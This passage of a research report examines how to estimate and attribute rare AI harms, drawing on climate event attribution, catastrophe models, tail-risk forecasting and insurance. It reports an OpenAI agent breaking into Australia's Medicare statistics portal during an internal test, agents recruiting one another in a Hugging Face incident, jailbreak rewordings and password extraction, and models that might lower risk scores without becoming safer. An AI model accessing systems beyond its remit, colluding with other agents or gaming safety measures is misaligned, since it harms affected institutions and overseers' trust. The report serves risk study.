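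### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, not in a public product. The case shows how late evidence can arrive when a company decides whether and when to tell anyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the government released to parliament.

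| Date in Australia | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach. |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, notice the email. |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms that the website has a vulnerability. |
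| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister announces the breach. |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

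OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. It took another month to tell Australia, and said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, so for 83 days Services Australia had no reason to preserve evidence. An agency that deleted its server logs after 60 days would have lost its record of the attack before the email arrived.

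Neither side could have explained the breach from its own records. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have, and the portal had a weakness that let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. If either problem had been absent, the breach would probably not have happened. A database that allows only one code per incident would have to classify the breach as either a misbehaving agent or an insecure website.

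Late discovery also distorts trends. Anyone who counted AI incidents in July would have missed this one, so the most recent months in a database tend to look safer than they were. Epidemiologists correct for similar delays in disease reports by using past delays to estimate how many cases have yet to be reported. This correction works less well when cases are found in batches, whenever a company searches its old logs.

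Even the newest laws, Article 73 and SB 53, would probably not have required a report of the breach, because nobody died or was injured, the known damage was small, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty, as The Standard reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027. The recommendation it accepted, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is more cautious than the headlines. The government has not published the findings of the review behind it.

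### Would wider mandatory reporting help?

Supporters of wider reporting duties want companies to report all AI incidents and near misses. The strongest reason is that companies have disclosed so little voluntarily, with only 33 reports from them among 1,901 incidents. Small harms can also add up to serious harm, which no single report would reveal. Reports of near misses would add evidence about safeguards that worked, which archives of harms leave out. There is also some evidence from mining that disclosure itself prevents harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

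The reporting burden depends on what counts as a near miss. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a day and its filter blocks a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000. If each blocked answer counted, the company would have to file 100,000 reports a day. No regulator could read them all, and the few that mattered would be hard to find. Companies would also miss many incidents despite their best efforts. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A reporting duty that covers only companies therefore needs to be combined with an easy way for users to report harm.

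Sharing evidence about incidents can put privacy at risk, because the most informative evidence about a chatbot's failure is often a private conversation, perhaps about illness or suicide. Removing names may not be enough, since attackers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Confidential reports, such as the Article 73 reports that companies send to authorities rather than publish, reduce this risk but also keep the evidence from independent researchers.

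Compulsory reports can also become shallow. Before 2011, US companies that warned investors about cybersecurity were more likely to suffer breaches later. Regulators then issued guidance that led companies to include such warnings regardless of their risk, and the link weakened. Answers to a "root cause" question on an incident form could easily become uninformative in the same way, especially if an honest answer might be used against the company in court.

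These objections apply more to detailed reports on everything than to wider reporting. A workable compromise would require a quick notice and a later causal analysis for serious harms. For near misses, it would require only totals and a small random sample with private details removed. Companies could list every contributing factor they know of instead of just one. They could also state how many uses the system had in the same period and how common the main factors were in ordinary use. These totals wouldn't reveal anyone's conversations, and they would let researchers calculate rates of harm, which they can't do from incident databases alone.

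## How are the causes of natural hazards broken down, and what carries over to AI?

Records of extreme weather are short too. The weather station at Portland's airport has collected data only since 1938, yet climate scientists try to estimate the frequency of heat so extreme that the city might see it once in several centuries. Climate scientists and insurers have developed three tools for explaining rare disasters: a scheme for sorting combined causes, the catastrophe model, and extreme event attribution. All three can help explain AI harms, though some parts apply much better than others.

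### Compound events

A compound event is a combination of weather or climate conditions that together add to the risk of harm. In their slides, Zscheischler and colleagues represent such events as a chain in which modulators influence drivers, drivers produce hazards, and hazards produce impacts. For example, La Niña, a periodic cooling of the tropical Pacific (the modulator), can influence large waves in the high-altitude winds (the driver). If these waves stay in one place, they can cause a drought and a heatwave (the hazards), which damage crops and feed wildfires (the impacts). Climate change can affect the earlier links in the chain.

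A natural hazard here is an event such as a drought or flood. Its closest counterpart in AI is a failure, such as a dangerous answer, although the OECD uses the term "AI hazard" more broadly. In the cleaning-products case, the modulator could be a product recall, and the driver could be the resulting rush of customers. The rush overloads the lookup service, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer (the failure), and a customer ends up in hospital (the impact).

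Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues (2020), in *A typology of compound weather and climate events*, distinguish four types.

| Type | What happens | Weather example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned | An existing condition makes a hazard more damaging | Heavy rain falls on snow-covered ground and causes a flood |
| Multivariate | Several drivers or hazards combine | A storm raises the sea at the coast and also swells the rivers |
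| Temporally compounding | One hazard follows another | Repeated rainstorms fill Lago Maggiore, an Alpine lake, until it floods |
| Spatially compounding | Hazards in several connected places add up | El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, brings drought to North America, South Africa and Brazil, and maize harvests fail in all three |

Zscheischler and colleagues accept that some events fit more than one type. Chun, Octavianti and colleagues (2024) also find the links hard to separate when they apply the scheme to floods and droughts in *Unravelling compound risks of hydrological extremes in a changing climate*. Heavy rain can be a driver or a hazard, depending on who is describing it. Their example of a preconditioned event, rain that triggers a flood and then a landslide, could just as easily be classed as temporally compounding.

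The types are still useful because each suggests something to test. *Guidelines for studying diverse types of compound weather and climate events* (Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues, 2021) tests whether spring weather affects how well plants survive a hot, dry summer. The researchers first used summer weather alone to predict which years would leave plants with exceptionally few leaves. Adding spring sunshine improved the predictions for crops but not for forests, whose deeper roots reach more water. In a dry summer, the chance of exceptionally sparse crops was 10% after a normal spring and 30% after a very sunny one.

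A developer could run the same test on a chatbot's logs. The developer would predict dangerous answers from the user's latest message alone, then add the length of the conversation and see whether the predictions improved. If they did, that would suggest that long conversations make the chatbot more prone to dangerous answers, though a long conversation might also just be a sign that the user is in distress.

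### How well the four types fit AI

Zscheischler and colleagues wrote about weather and climate, so applying their types to AI is only an analogy, used here for explanation.

The preconditioned type carries over well to AI. A model update can make a chatbot more sycophantic, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, but do no damage until someone asks whether to stop taking their medicine. Similarly, Uber removed the second operator from its test cars months before the crash in Tempe. One difference is that OpenAI could remove the precondition by restoring an earlier model within days, whereas nobody can clear the snow from a mountain range before it rains.

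The cleaning-products case fits the multivariate type because a recall makes overloads and unusual questions common in the same hour, much as one storm raises both the sea and the rivers. The Cruise robotaxi case roughly fits too, since the car dragged a pedestrian because of two errors, one about the side of the impact and one in its map. But sea and river levels rise gradually, so Bevacqua and colleagues could use ordinary days to estimate how the two combine to set the water level in Perth, Australia. A map label is either right or wrong, so ordinary days, when it is right, provide little evidence of what happens when it is wrong.

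The temporally compounding type doesn't fit AI incidents well. In the Cruise crash, each event led to the next, whereas one rainstorm over Lago Maggiore doesn't have to cause another. A long chatbot conversation is more like the lake, because each message may weaken the safeguards a little further. However, the chatbot's answers also affect what the user writes next, while a full lake doesn't bring more rain. Some weather does have such feedback. For example, heat dries the soil, and dry soil then cools the air less.

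A flaw that appears in many places at once fits the spatially compounding type well. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes the practice of building many applications on one general-purpose model as particularly vulnerable to cascading effects. The word "spatially" is misleading for AI, though, because a hospital in Oslo and a bank in Lima may depend on the same model while two hospitals on one street do not. An investigator therefore needs a list of the model's customers to find where the flaw could cause harm.

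The four types also don't separate failures that spread from failures that share a cause, a distinction that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats as essential for assessing combined harm. The Hugging Face incident, which began in OpenAI's internal tests, probably involved both. The agents had the same impossible tasks and lacked the same safeguards, and they also recruited one another through a message board. The distinction affects the choice of repair, because closing the message board would have slowed the recruiting but not fixed a flaw that every agent already had.

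### Catastrophe models

Insurers can't price hurricane cover from last year's claims, because most years have no major hurricane. They instead use a catastrophe model, which simulates many possible events and calculates the losses from each. *NatPar* (Assa, 2026) describes the four standard parts of such a model. The right-hand column extends them to AI by analogy.

| Part | For a natural hazard | For an AI system |
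|---|---|---|
| Hazard | How often events occur, how strong they are and where they strike | How often the system fails, how badly, and for which users |
| Exposure | What is at risk, where it is and what it is worth | Who relies on the system, for what, and how often |
| Vulnerability | How much damage an event of a given strength does | How much harm follows a failure, given the checks around it |
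| Financial terms | Deductibles, limits and other rules that decide what the insurer pays | The same, plus any cap on the developer's liability |

An analyst has to decide where hazard ends and vulnerability begins. A practical rule is to count a failure only when it leaves the system, and to treat everything afterwards as vulnerability. Under this rule, a dangerous draft that a filter blocks does not count as a failure. A wrong drug dose is the same failure whether it reaches a hospital with a careful pharmacist or a patient at home, but the patient at home is much more vulnerable. Financial terms affect who pays for a harm but not its size, so a study of causes can usually ignore them.

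The main output is an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that a year's losses will be higher than any chosen amount. Insurers often convert these probabilities to return periods, so a loss with a 1% chance in any year is called a "100-year" loss. They draw one curve for the year's total loss and another for its largest single event. Thousands of unrelated small AI errors and one disastrous update might produce the same total, but only the update would count as a large loss on the second curve.

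The curve is more informative than an average. For example, suppose 1,000 insured companies each have a 2% chance per year of an AI failure that costs them $1 million. After a $200,000 deductible, the insurer pays $800,000 per claim, or $16 million in an average year.

| | Companies use unrelated models | All companies use one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost to the insurer | $16 million a year | $16 million a year |
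| Typical year | $9 million to $23 million | nothing |
| Chance of paying over $100 million in a year | practically zero | 2% |
| Cost when the shared model fails | does not apply | $800 million |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls this accumulation risk, the danger that one event will produce claims on many policies at once. It is a serious obstacle to insuring AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that if a shared model failed, everyone insured against that failure could claim at the same time, and that a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than they would plausibly pay.

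Developers' status pages and reports on past failures give some idea of how often a model breaks down, but there is hardly any evidence on how strongly the largest losses cluster. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that because AI catastrophes have left too few loss records to estimate this directly, the only option is to borrow figures from similar events, such as cloud outages, compromised software suppliers and faulty model releases. Outages are probably a fair guide to what happens when a model stops working, but they are a poor guide to bad advice, which can go unnoticed for weeks while people continue to act on it.

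### How extreme event attribution works

Extreme event attribution estimates how much human influence on the climate changed the probability of an event such as a heatwave. Researchers define the event, then use climate models to simulate the world with and without human influence. They estimate the event's probability with human influence (p1) and without it (p0), then divide p1 by p0 to get the probability ratio. The probability of necessity (PN), described earlier, can also be calculated from p1 and p0.

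At the end of June 2021, a heatwave struck the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada and caused an estimated 900 additional deaths. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, defined the event as the year's highest daily maximum temperature, averaged over a region that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They chose the region because many people live there, not because the heat was most unusual there. By this measure, the temperature reached 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C.

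Philip and colleagues used 21 climate models that reproduced the region's usual temperatures reasonably well. For most of them, they used the cooler climate of the late 19th century to represent a world without human influence. For one model, they had separate simulations covering 3,823 years without human influence and 4,090 years with it.

Philip and colleagues estimated from weather observations alone that climate change had made such heat 390 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from about 3 to infinity. After combining observations and models, they concluded that the heatwave would have been at least 150 times rarer without human influence, which gives a PN above 0.99. They also estimated that an equally rare heatwave in the late 19th century would have been about 2°C cooler.

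#### Assumptions about the tail

No temperature record is long enough to count thousand-year heatwaves, so Philip and colleagues fitted a curve to the hottest day of each year and extended it to rarer extremes. Their estimate depended heavily on how they treated the 2021 temperature.

| Treatment of the 2021 temperature | How often such heat should occur in today's climate |
|---|---|
| Left out | Never, because the curve ends at about 35.5°C |
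| Left out, but the curve must allow 39.7°C | Less than once in 10,000 years |
| Included | About once in 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100 years |

Philip and colleagues found none of these fully satisfying and chose to include it. This choice also affected the climate models' results, because the team defined the event in each model as the temperature that model reaches on average once in a thousand years. They also assumed that the 2021 heatwave was extremely bad luck within the usual pattern of heatwaves. If some process had amplified the heat in a new way, they would not expect the method to work.

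Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, tried to do better without using the 2021 data. When they fitted a separate curve to each American weather station, 38% of stations recorded temperatures in 2021 that were higher than their curves allowed. That share fell to 28% when they added drought, El Niño and urban growth to the analysis, to about 10% when they also used information from neighbouring places, and to 3.4% when they also allowed for heatwaves that affect many stations at once.

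The benefit of each improvement depends on which others are already in place, as with interacting causes of harm. The figure was 9.4% in an earlier version of the full analysis that left out only urban growth.

Li and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution*, found that assumptions about extremes can change whether human influence appears to have raised or lowered the risk. They applied several statistical models to the same simulations of heavy winter rain in Europe. One model assumed that the link between extremes in neighbouring places stays equally strong as the rain becomes more extreme, and its results suggested that human influence had mostly reduced the risk. Another let the link weaken, and its results suggested an increase. Li and Castro-Camilo trust the second model more because it better matched the link in the simulated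 rainfall. Hardly anyone has the data to make the same check for AI.

#### Definition of the event

Philip and colleagues also analysed three cities separately. These results come from observations alone.

| Place | Highest temperature | Estimated return period | Lower limit of the probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 39.7°C | 1,000 years | 3.2 |
| Portland | 46.7°C | 700 years | 6 |
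| Seattle | 42.2°C | 300 years | 7 |
| New Westminster, near Vancouver | 41.4°C | 1,000 years | 170 |

The estimated rarity of the same heatwave varied more than threefold depending on the location chosen. Other choices mattered less. When Philip and colleagues averaged the heat over five or ten days instead of one, the estimated increase in temperature hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues found that greenhouse gases had made the heat at least three times as likely at most of their stations. This is compatible with the other study's "at least 150 times" because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues studied individual stations, used only American ones although the heat was most intense in Canada, and compared 2021 with greenhouse gas levels in 1950 instead of the late 19th century. A probability ratio gets most of its meaning from definitions like these, so quoting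 it without them is uninformative.

### What carries over to AI

Hazard can be separated from exposure in almost the same way for AI. Assa notes that climate risk assessments need to separate them because the two can change together and magnify or offset each other. Suppose reported harms from a chatbot triple in a year while its use doubles. Doubled use accounts for only part of the increase, because reported harms per use also rose by a factor of 1.5. This could be because the model became worse, people began using it for riskier purposes, or more harms came to light. A developer that looked only at the tripling might retrain the model even though it had barely changed.

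The search for joint conditions also carries over. Chun and colleagues warn that studying one hazard at a time can mislead when hazards are not independent, and testing one safeguard at a time can mislead for the same reason. Bevacqua and colleagues started with years in which plants did badly and compared the weather before them with the weather in other years. A developer could similarly compare conversations that led to dangerous answers with a sample of ordinary ones, looking for pairs of conditions that occur together unusually often before dangerous answers. Bevacqua and colleagues defined exceptionally bad years so that about one in 20 qualified, which gave them plenty of cases. Injuries from a chatbot are far rarer, so developers have good reason to study dangerous answers instead.

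The most useful habit to borrow may be defining the event before estimating its probability. Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of its chatbot on the same conversations to find out whether an update made it dangerously agreeable.

| Event | Old version | New version | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer flatters the user | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| The answer supports stopping a prescribed medicine | 1 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 | 20 |

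Both ratios are correct, so someone who chose the definition after seeing the results could make the update look either alarming or only mildly annoying. The developer should write down the definition before seeing the results and base it on who could be hurt, much as Philip and colleagues based their region on where people live. The event also has to be common enough to measure. If neither version supported stopping the medicine in 10,000 runs, the ratio would be zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues had this problem at about 7% of their stations, where the fitted curves gave the heat zero probability both with and without the added greenhouse gases.

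Unlike a climate scientist, the developer can run the actual system with and without the update, but no physical law predicts what a person will do after reading its answer.

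## What is lost when there are no physical drivers?

A physical driver is a measurable physical process that raises the chance or strength of a natural hazard. Rainfall is a physical driver of river floods, and hydrologists everywhere measure it in the same units. Because rain falls before a river floods, its most obvious use is as a warning.

Physical drivers also follow laws that hold outside the conditions anyone has observed. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so scientists can estimate how much heavier extreme rain might become in a climate that no weather station has recorded. They build such laws into simulators, like the climate model that supplied thousands of years of simulated weather for the study of the 2021 Pacific heatwave. They can then check the simulators against long records such as lake sediments, which preserve traces of floods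 much older than any weather station.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) directly contrasts climate science with the analysis of advanced AI. Climate scientists have defined quantities to measure, such as sea level, and physical models that turn them into predictions, whereas analysts of advanced AI can't even list everything that might go wrong. The rest of the comparison with weather is mostly inference from work on forecasting and insurance that was written for other purposes.

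### Where AI differs

Researchers have not agreed on a quantity that rises before an AI system fails, as a river rises before it floods a town. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a system that stays safe while a control parameter is below a threshold and jumps to a harmful state once the parameter passes it. Under this model, developers who knew the parameter could estimate the chance of disaster from how often it came near the threshold. But Perrier says it is still open to debate what the parameter is, and the candidates are as different as computing power and the strength of attacks. The mathematics also needs correcting, because one part assumes that damage is greatest just past the threshold and another assumes that damage grows with distance from it.

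Some measurable conditions precede failures. Conversation length is one, since OpenAI has said its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. But there is no known law for how much the risk rises with each message, and a curve fitted to one model could be wrong for the next.

AI systems also change abruptly. The climate changes over decades, but OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic within two days. Developers can rerun an old model, which climate scientists cannot do with the atmosphere, but its failures are only a rough guide to the new model's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, and that new uses and weaknesses appear about as quickly. It concludes that risk models based on past losses will always lag behind.

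People adapt to AI systems too. Unlike a storm hitting a sea wall, an attacker searches for the weakest part of a filter and can then publish it for others to use. Ordinary users also give a system harder work once it has handled easy work. Carpenter and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend might avoid the harmful actions people have prepared for and choose others that nobody has imagined.

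Distance limits most natural disasters. An insurer with customers in Florida and Japan doesn't expect one hurricane to hit both, but copies of one model can fail in both places at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. The paper notes that criminals can deceive employees much as they deceive AI agents, but no update changes how every employee thinks at the same time. A flaw in a popular model is therefore a common cause that can defeat safeguards at thousands of companies.

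Finally, the form of a harm may be unknown. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, so they mainly need to find out how often it happens. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with the most advanced AI, no one has thought of some of the events that need probabilities. Developers can also leave a known problem off their list of things to test, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in April 2025.

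### Forecasting the worst query

Some researchers have looked for a substitute for physical drivers in the model itself. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that climate scientists use to extrapolate from recorded temperatures to higher ones.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a model can answer the same query safely thousands of times and then dangerously. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it gets a bad answer. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion would almost certainly both pass a single test, although the first is 100,000 times as likely to get a bad answer.

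A model often has some chance of responding harmfully to a request even when its most likely answer is harmless. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes an experiment with 313 harmful requests and five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

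The method of Jones and colleagues has four steps:

1. Take a sample of the queries expected in deployment, and estimate the probability p of a bad answer to each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of its rarity.
4. Extend the line to the rarer queries that a large deployment will contain.

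If one query in n reaches a given score, the line is

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

where a and b come from the fit. The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the tails of most well-behaved distributions approach one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, which appears as a straight line on this scale.

An invented example shows what the line can reveal. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds the probabilities in the first two rows.

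| Rarity of the query | Chance of a bad answer | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | −0.14 | forecast |

The score rises by 0.69 each time the query becomes ten times rarer. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures, but if the line holds, the worst of a million queries would fail about a third of the time.

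The line gives the risk of a typical worst query, but a developer may also want the chance of receiving any query above some limit t. Let F(t) be the share of queries whose elicitation probability is t or less. If the queries are independent, all n of them stay within the limit with probability F(t)ⁿ, so

P(worst of n exceeds t) = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

Suppose one query in a million exceeds t. In a million queries, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. Three million queries raise it to 95%, which is the rule of three in reverse. For a million queries, multiplying the rate by the number of queries gives 1, which is the average number of such queries rather than the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses this product as a probability in a footnote about harmful answers, but the approximation works only when the product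 is well below 1.

A query above the limit may still get a safe answer. If t is 10%, a query just above it will get one about nine times in ten. Conversely, Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small chances add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on four versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

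The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who relies on one may release an unsafe model.

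Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate this directly from the model's word probabilities, but it leaves out every other way to phrase the same information. A smaller experiment used sampled answers. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

The researchers also tested the method on ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option gave it more power or kept it running. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from its behaviour as a working assistant.

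None of the forecasts reached beyond 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, twice as far on a logarithmic scale as their longest forecast.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) doesn't depend on one fixed sentence. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access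 to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

The researchers then used the formula for the worst of n queries to predict risk on queries they had held back. They had 7,725 queries, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and randomly assigned 30% to the test and 70% to a simulated deployment. The predictions were close, but this was easier than forecasting real use because rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups and the simulated deployment was only a little over twice the size of the test.

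### When use shifts or attackers search

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the straight-line forecast assumes that the line stays straight up to the scale of the deployment and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures.

They checked the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

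A rare kind of query can cause harm that testing misses. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a disguise that nearly always gets past the safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including one, and the other queries contain no information about the disguise. A deployment of a million queries would include about ten. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method could predict such failures if it sees only the common queries and these carry little information about the rare ones.

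Forecasts become less accurate when use shifts between testing and deployment. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test queries only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment queries from stronger types, and the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two patterns of use that are almost identical by standard measures can differ without limit in the tail if the deployment is large enough. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* warns that a shift in use can make a model's worst behaviour much more likely.

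The formula's result is sensitive to the share of queries above the limit. If a shift raises that share from one in a million to one in 100,000, the chance that at least one of a million queries exceeds the limit rises from 63% to more than 99.99%.

The formula F(t)ⁿ doesn't hold for attackers, because it treats queries as independent draws, while someone trying to get around a safeguard looks at each answer and improves the next attempt. Even harmless-looking changes to a request can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings by another model. Getting a harmful answer by repeating the original request would take about a million attempts on average, while an attacker who found that rewording would need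 about five and could then share it with thousands of others.

Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts in use or attackers who adapt. They suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would help with gradual changes but much less with sudden ones, such as when someone publishes a new attack.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

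Making a model more dangerous can improve its forecast, since raising the risk of ordinary queries can also straighten the line. In one run without protection against this, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a query's score.

The main language experiment was a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the queries were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 queries usually contained no such attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training that simply lowered the risk. Both kinds of training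 made the password almost impossible to extract.

The advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. In a simulated maze with traps, the method reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training to perform well reduced it 15-fold. On the real toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error 3.2-fold, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the model had not trained on.

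Hazard science can't do this, since nobody can change the atmosphere to make storms more predictable. But the largest model that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer. Their score covered only the first word or word fragment of the reply, so a model could have passed and still revealed the password later. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before. They recommend doing such checks with measurements that weren't used in training.

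Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in real time, as a measure of how close a model is to some unwanted behaviour. This score would be a substitute for a physical driver, though that comparison is an inference, not their claim. It resembles a driver because developers can measure it before anyone is hurt. But unlike rainfall, which causes floods, an elicitation probability is the chance of the failure itself, so a developer who sees it rise still has to find out why. It also covers only the model's answer, so developers can't use it to predict whether a person will act on that answer.

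### Borrowing from cyber losses and cloud outages

Insurers need to estimate financial losses, not just bad answers, and they can't wait decades for a record of AI claims, so some draw on losses that seem similar. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* cites actuarial research on cloud outages that treats the length of an outage as the uncertain quantity. Hours of downtime are easy to measure and price, but bad advice has no equivalent unit.

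*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares a failure at a major AI provider to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed millions of computers worldwide. It puts the US losses at tens of billions of dollars. The comparison fits a shared fault that everyone notices at once, but according to the same report, AI agents often fail silently, appearing to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

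Cyber insurance is also a weak basis for estimating the severity of AI losses. Carpenter and colleagues cite a review of cyber insurance methods which found that relatively few papers had analysed how severe the losses are. An AI insurer who uses a severity curve from cyber insurance may therefore be relying on a guess.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, many of whose authors work in insurance, accepts that past losses won't be enough. It proposes using safety test results as "quasi-actuarial data" and adjusting the price for each system's safeguards. Prices would then respond faster when a model changes, but insurers would also face the forecasters' problem, since a test can miss the rare queries that cause the largest claims.

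Nuclear power is a less encouraging precedent for insuring chatbots than it looks. Some cite it as evidence that insurers can price a dangerous technology with few accidents to learn from, and describe the pricing of the 1970s as remarkably accurate. But nuclear engineers could calculate how a reactor would heat up if its cooling failed, and a chatbot's insurers have no such calculation.

The report recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. That would protect insurers from the largest shared losses but leave their customers uninsured against them. The report predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes up to about $50 billion, and almost none beyond that without government help.

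### Scenarios for harms nobody has seen

Test scores and past claims are of little use for a harm that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose a routine called "dark speculation" for imagining events in the third group and then quantifying them.

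One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. The organisers combine these figures with data on real events, publish the result and commission another story. This process is based on an American exercise in which insurers must estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

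Suppose an imagined catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst who relied on past events and had only a 20% chance of thinking of it would underestimate the expected loss by an average of $80 million. In the mathematics of Carpenter and colleagues, removing this underestimate is the main statistical benefit of speculation. This assumes that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average, which is hard to check when the event has never happened.

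A vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Partly for this reason, Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters, who can then give a frightening story a very low probability. They also want each story to include at least one action that would have prevented the loss. Such a story provides a possible safeguard as well as a price, much as a counterfactual does for a past incident.

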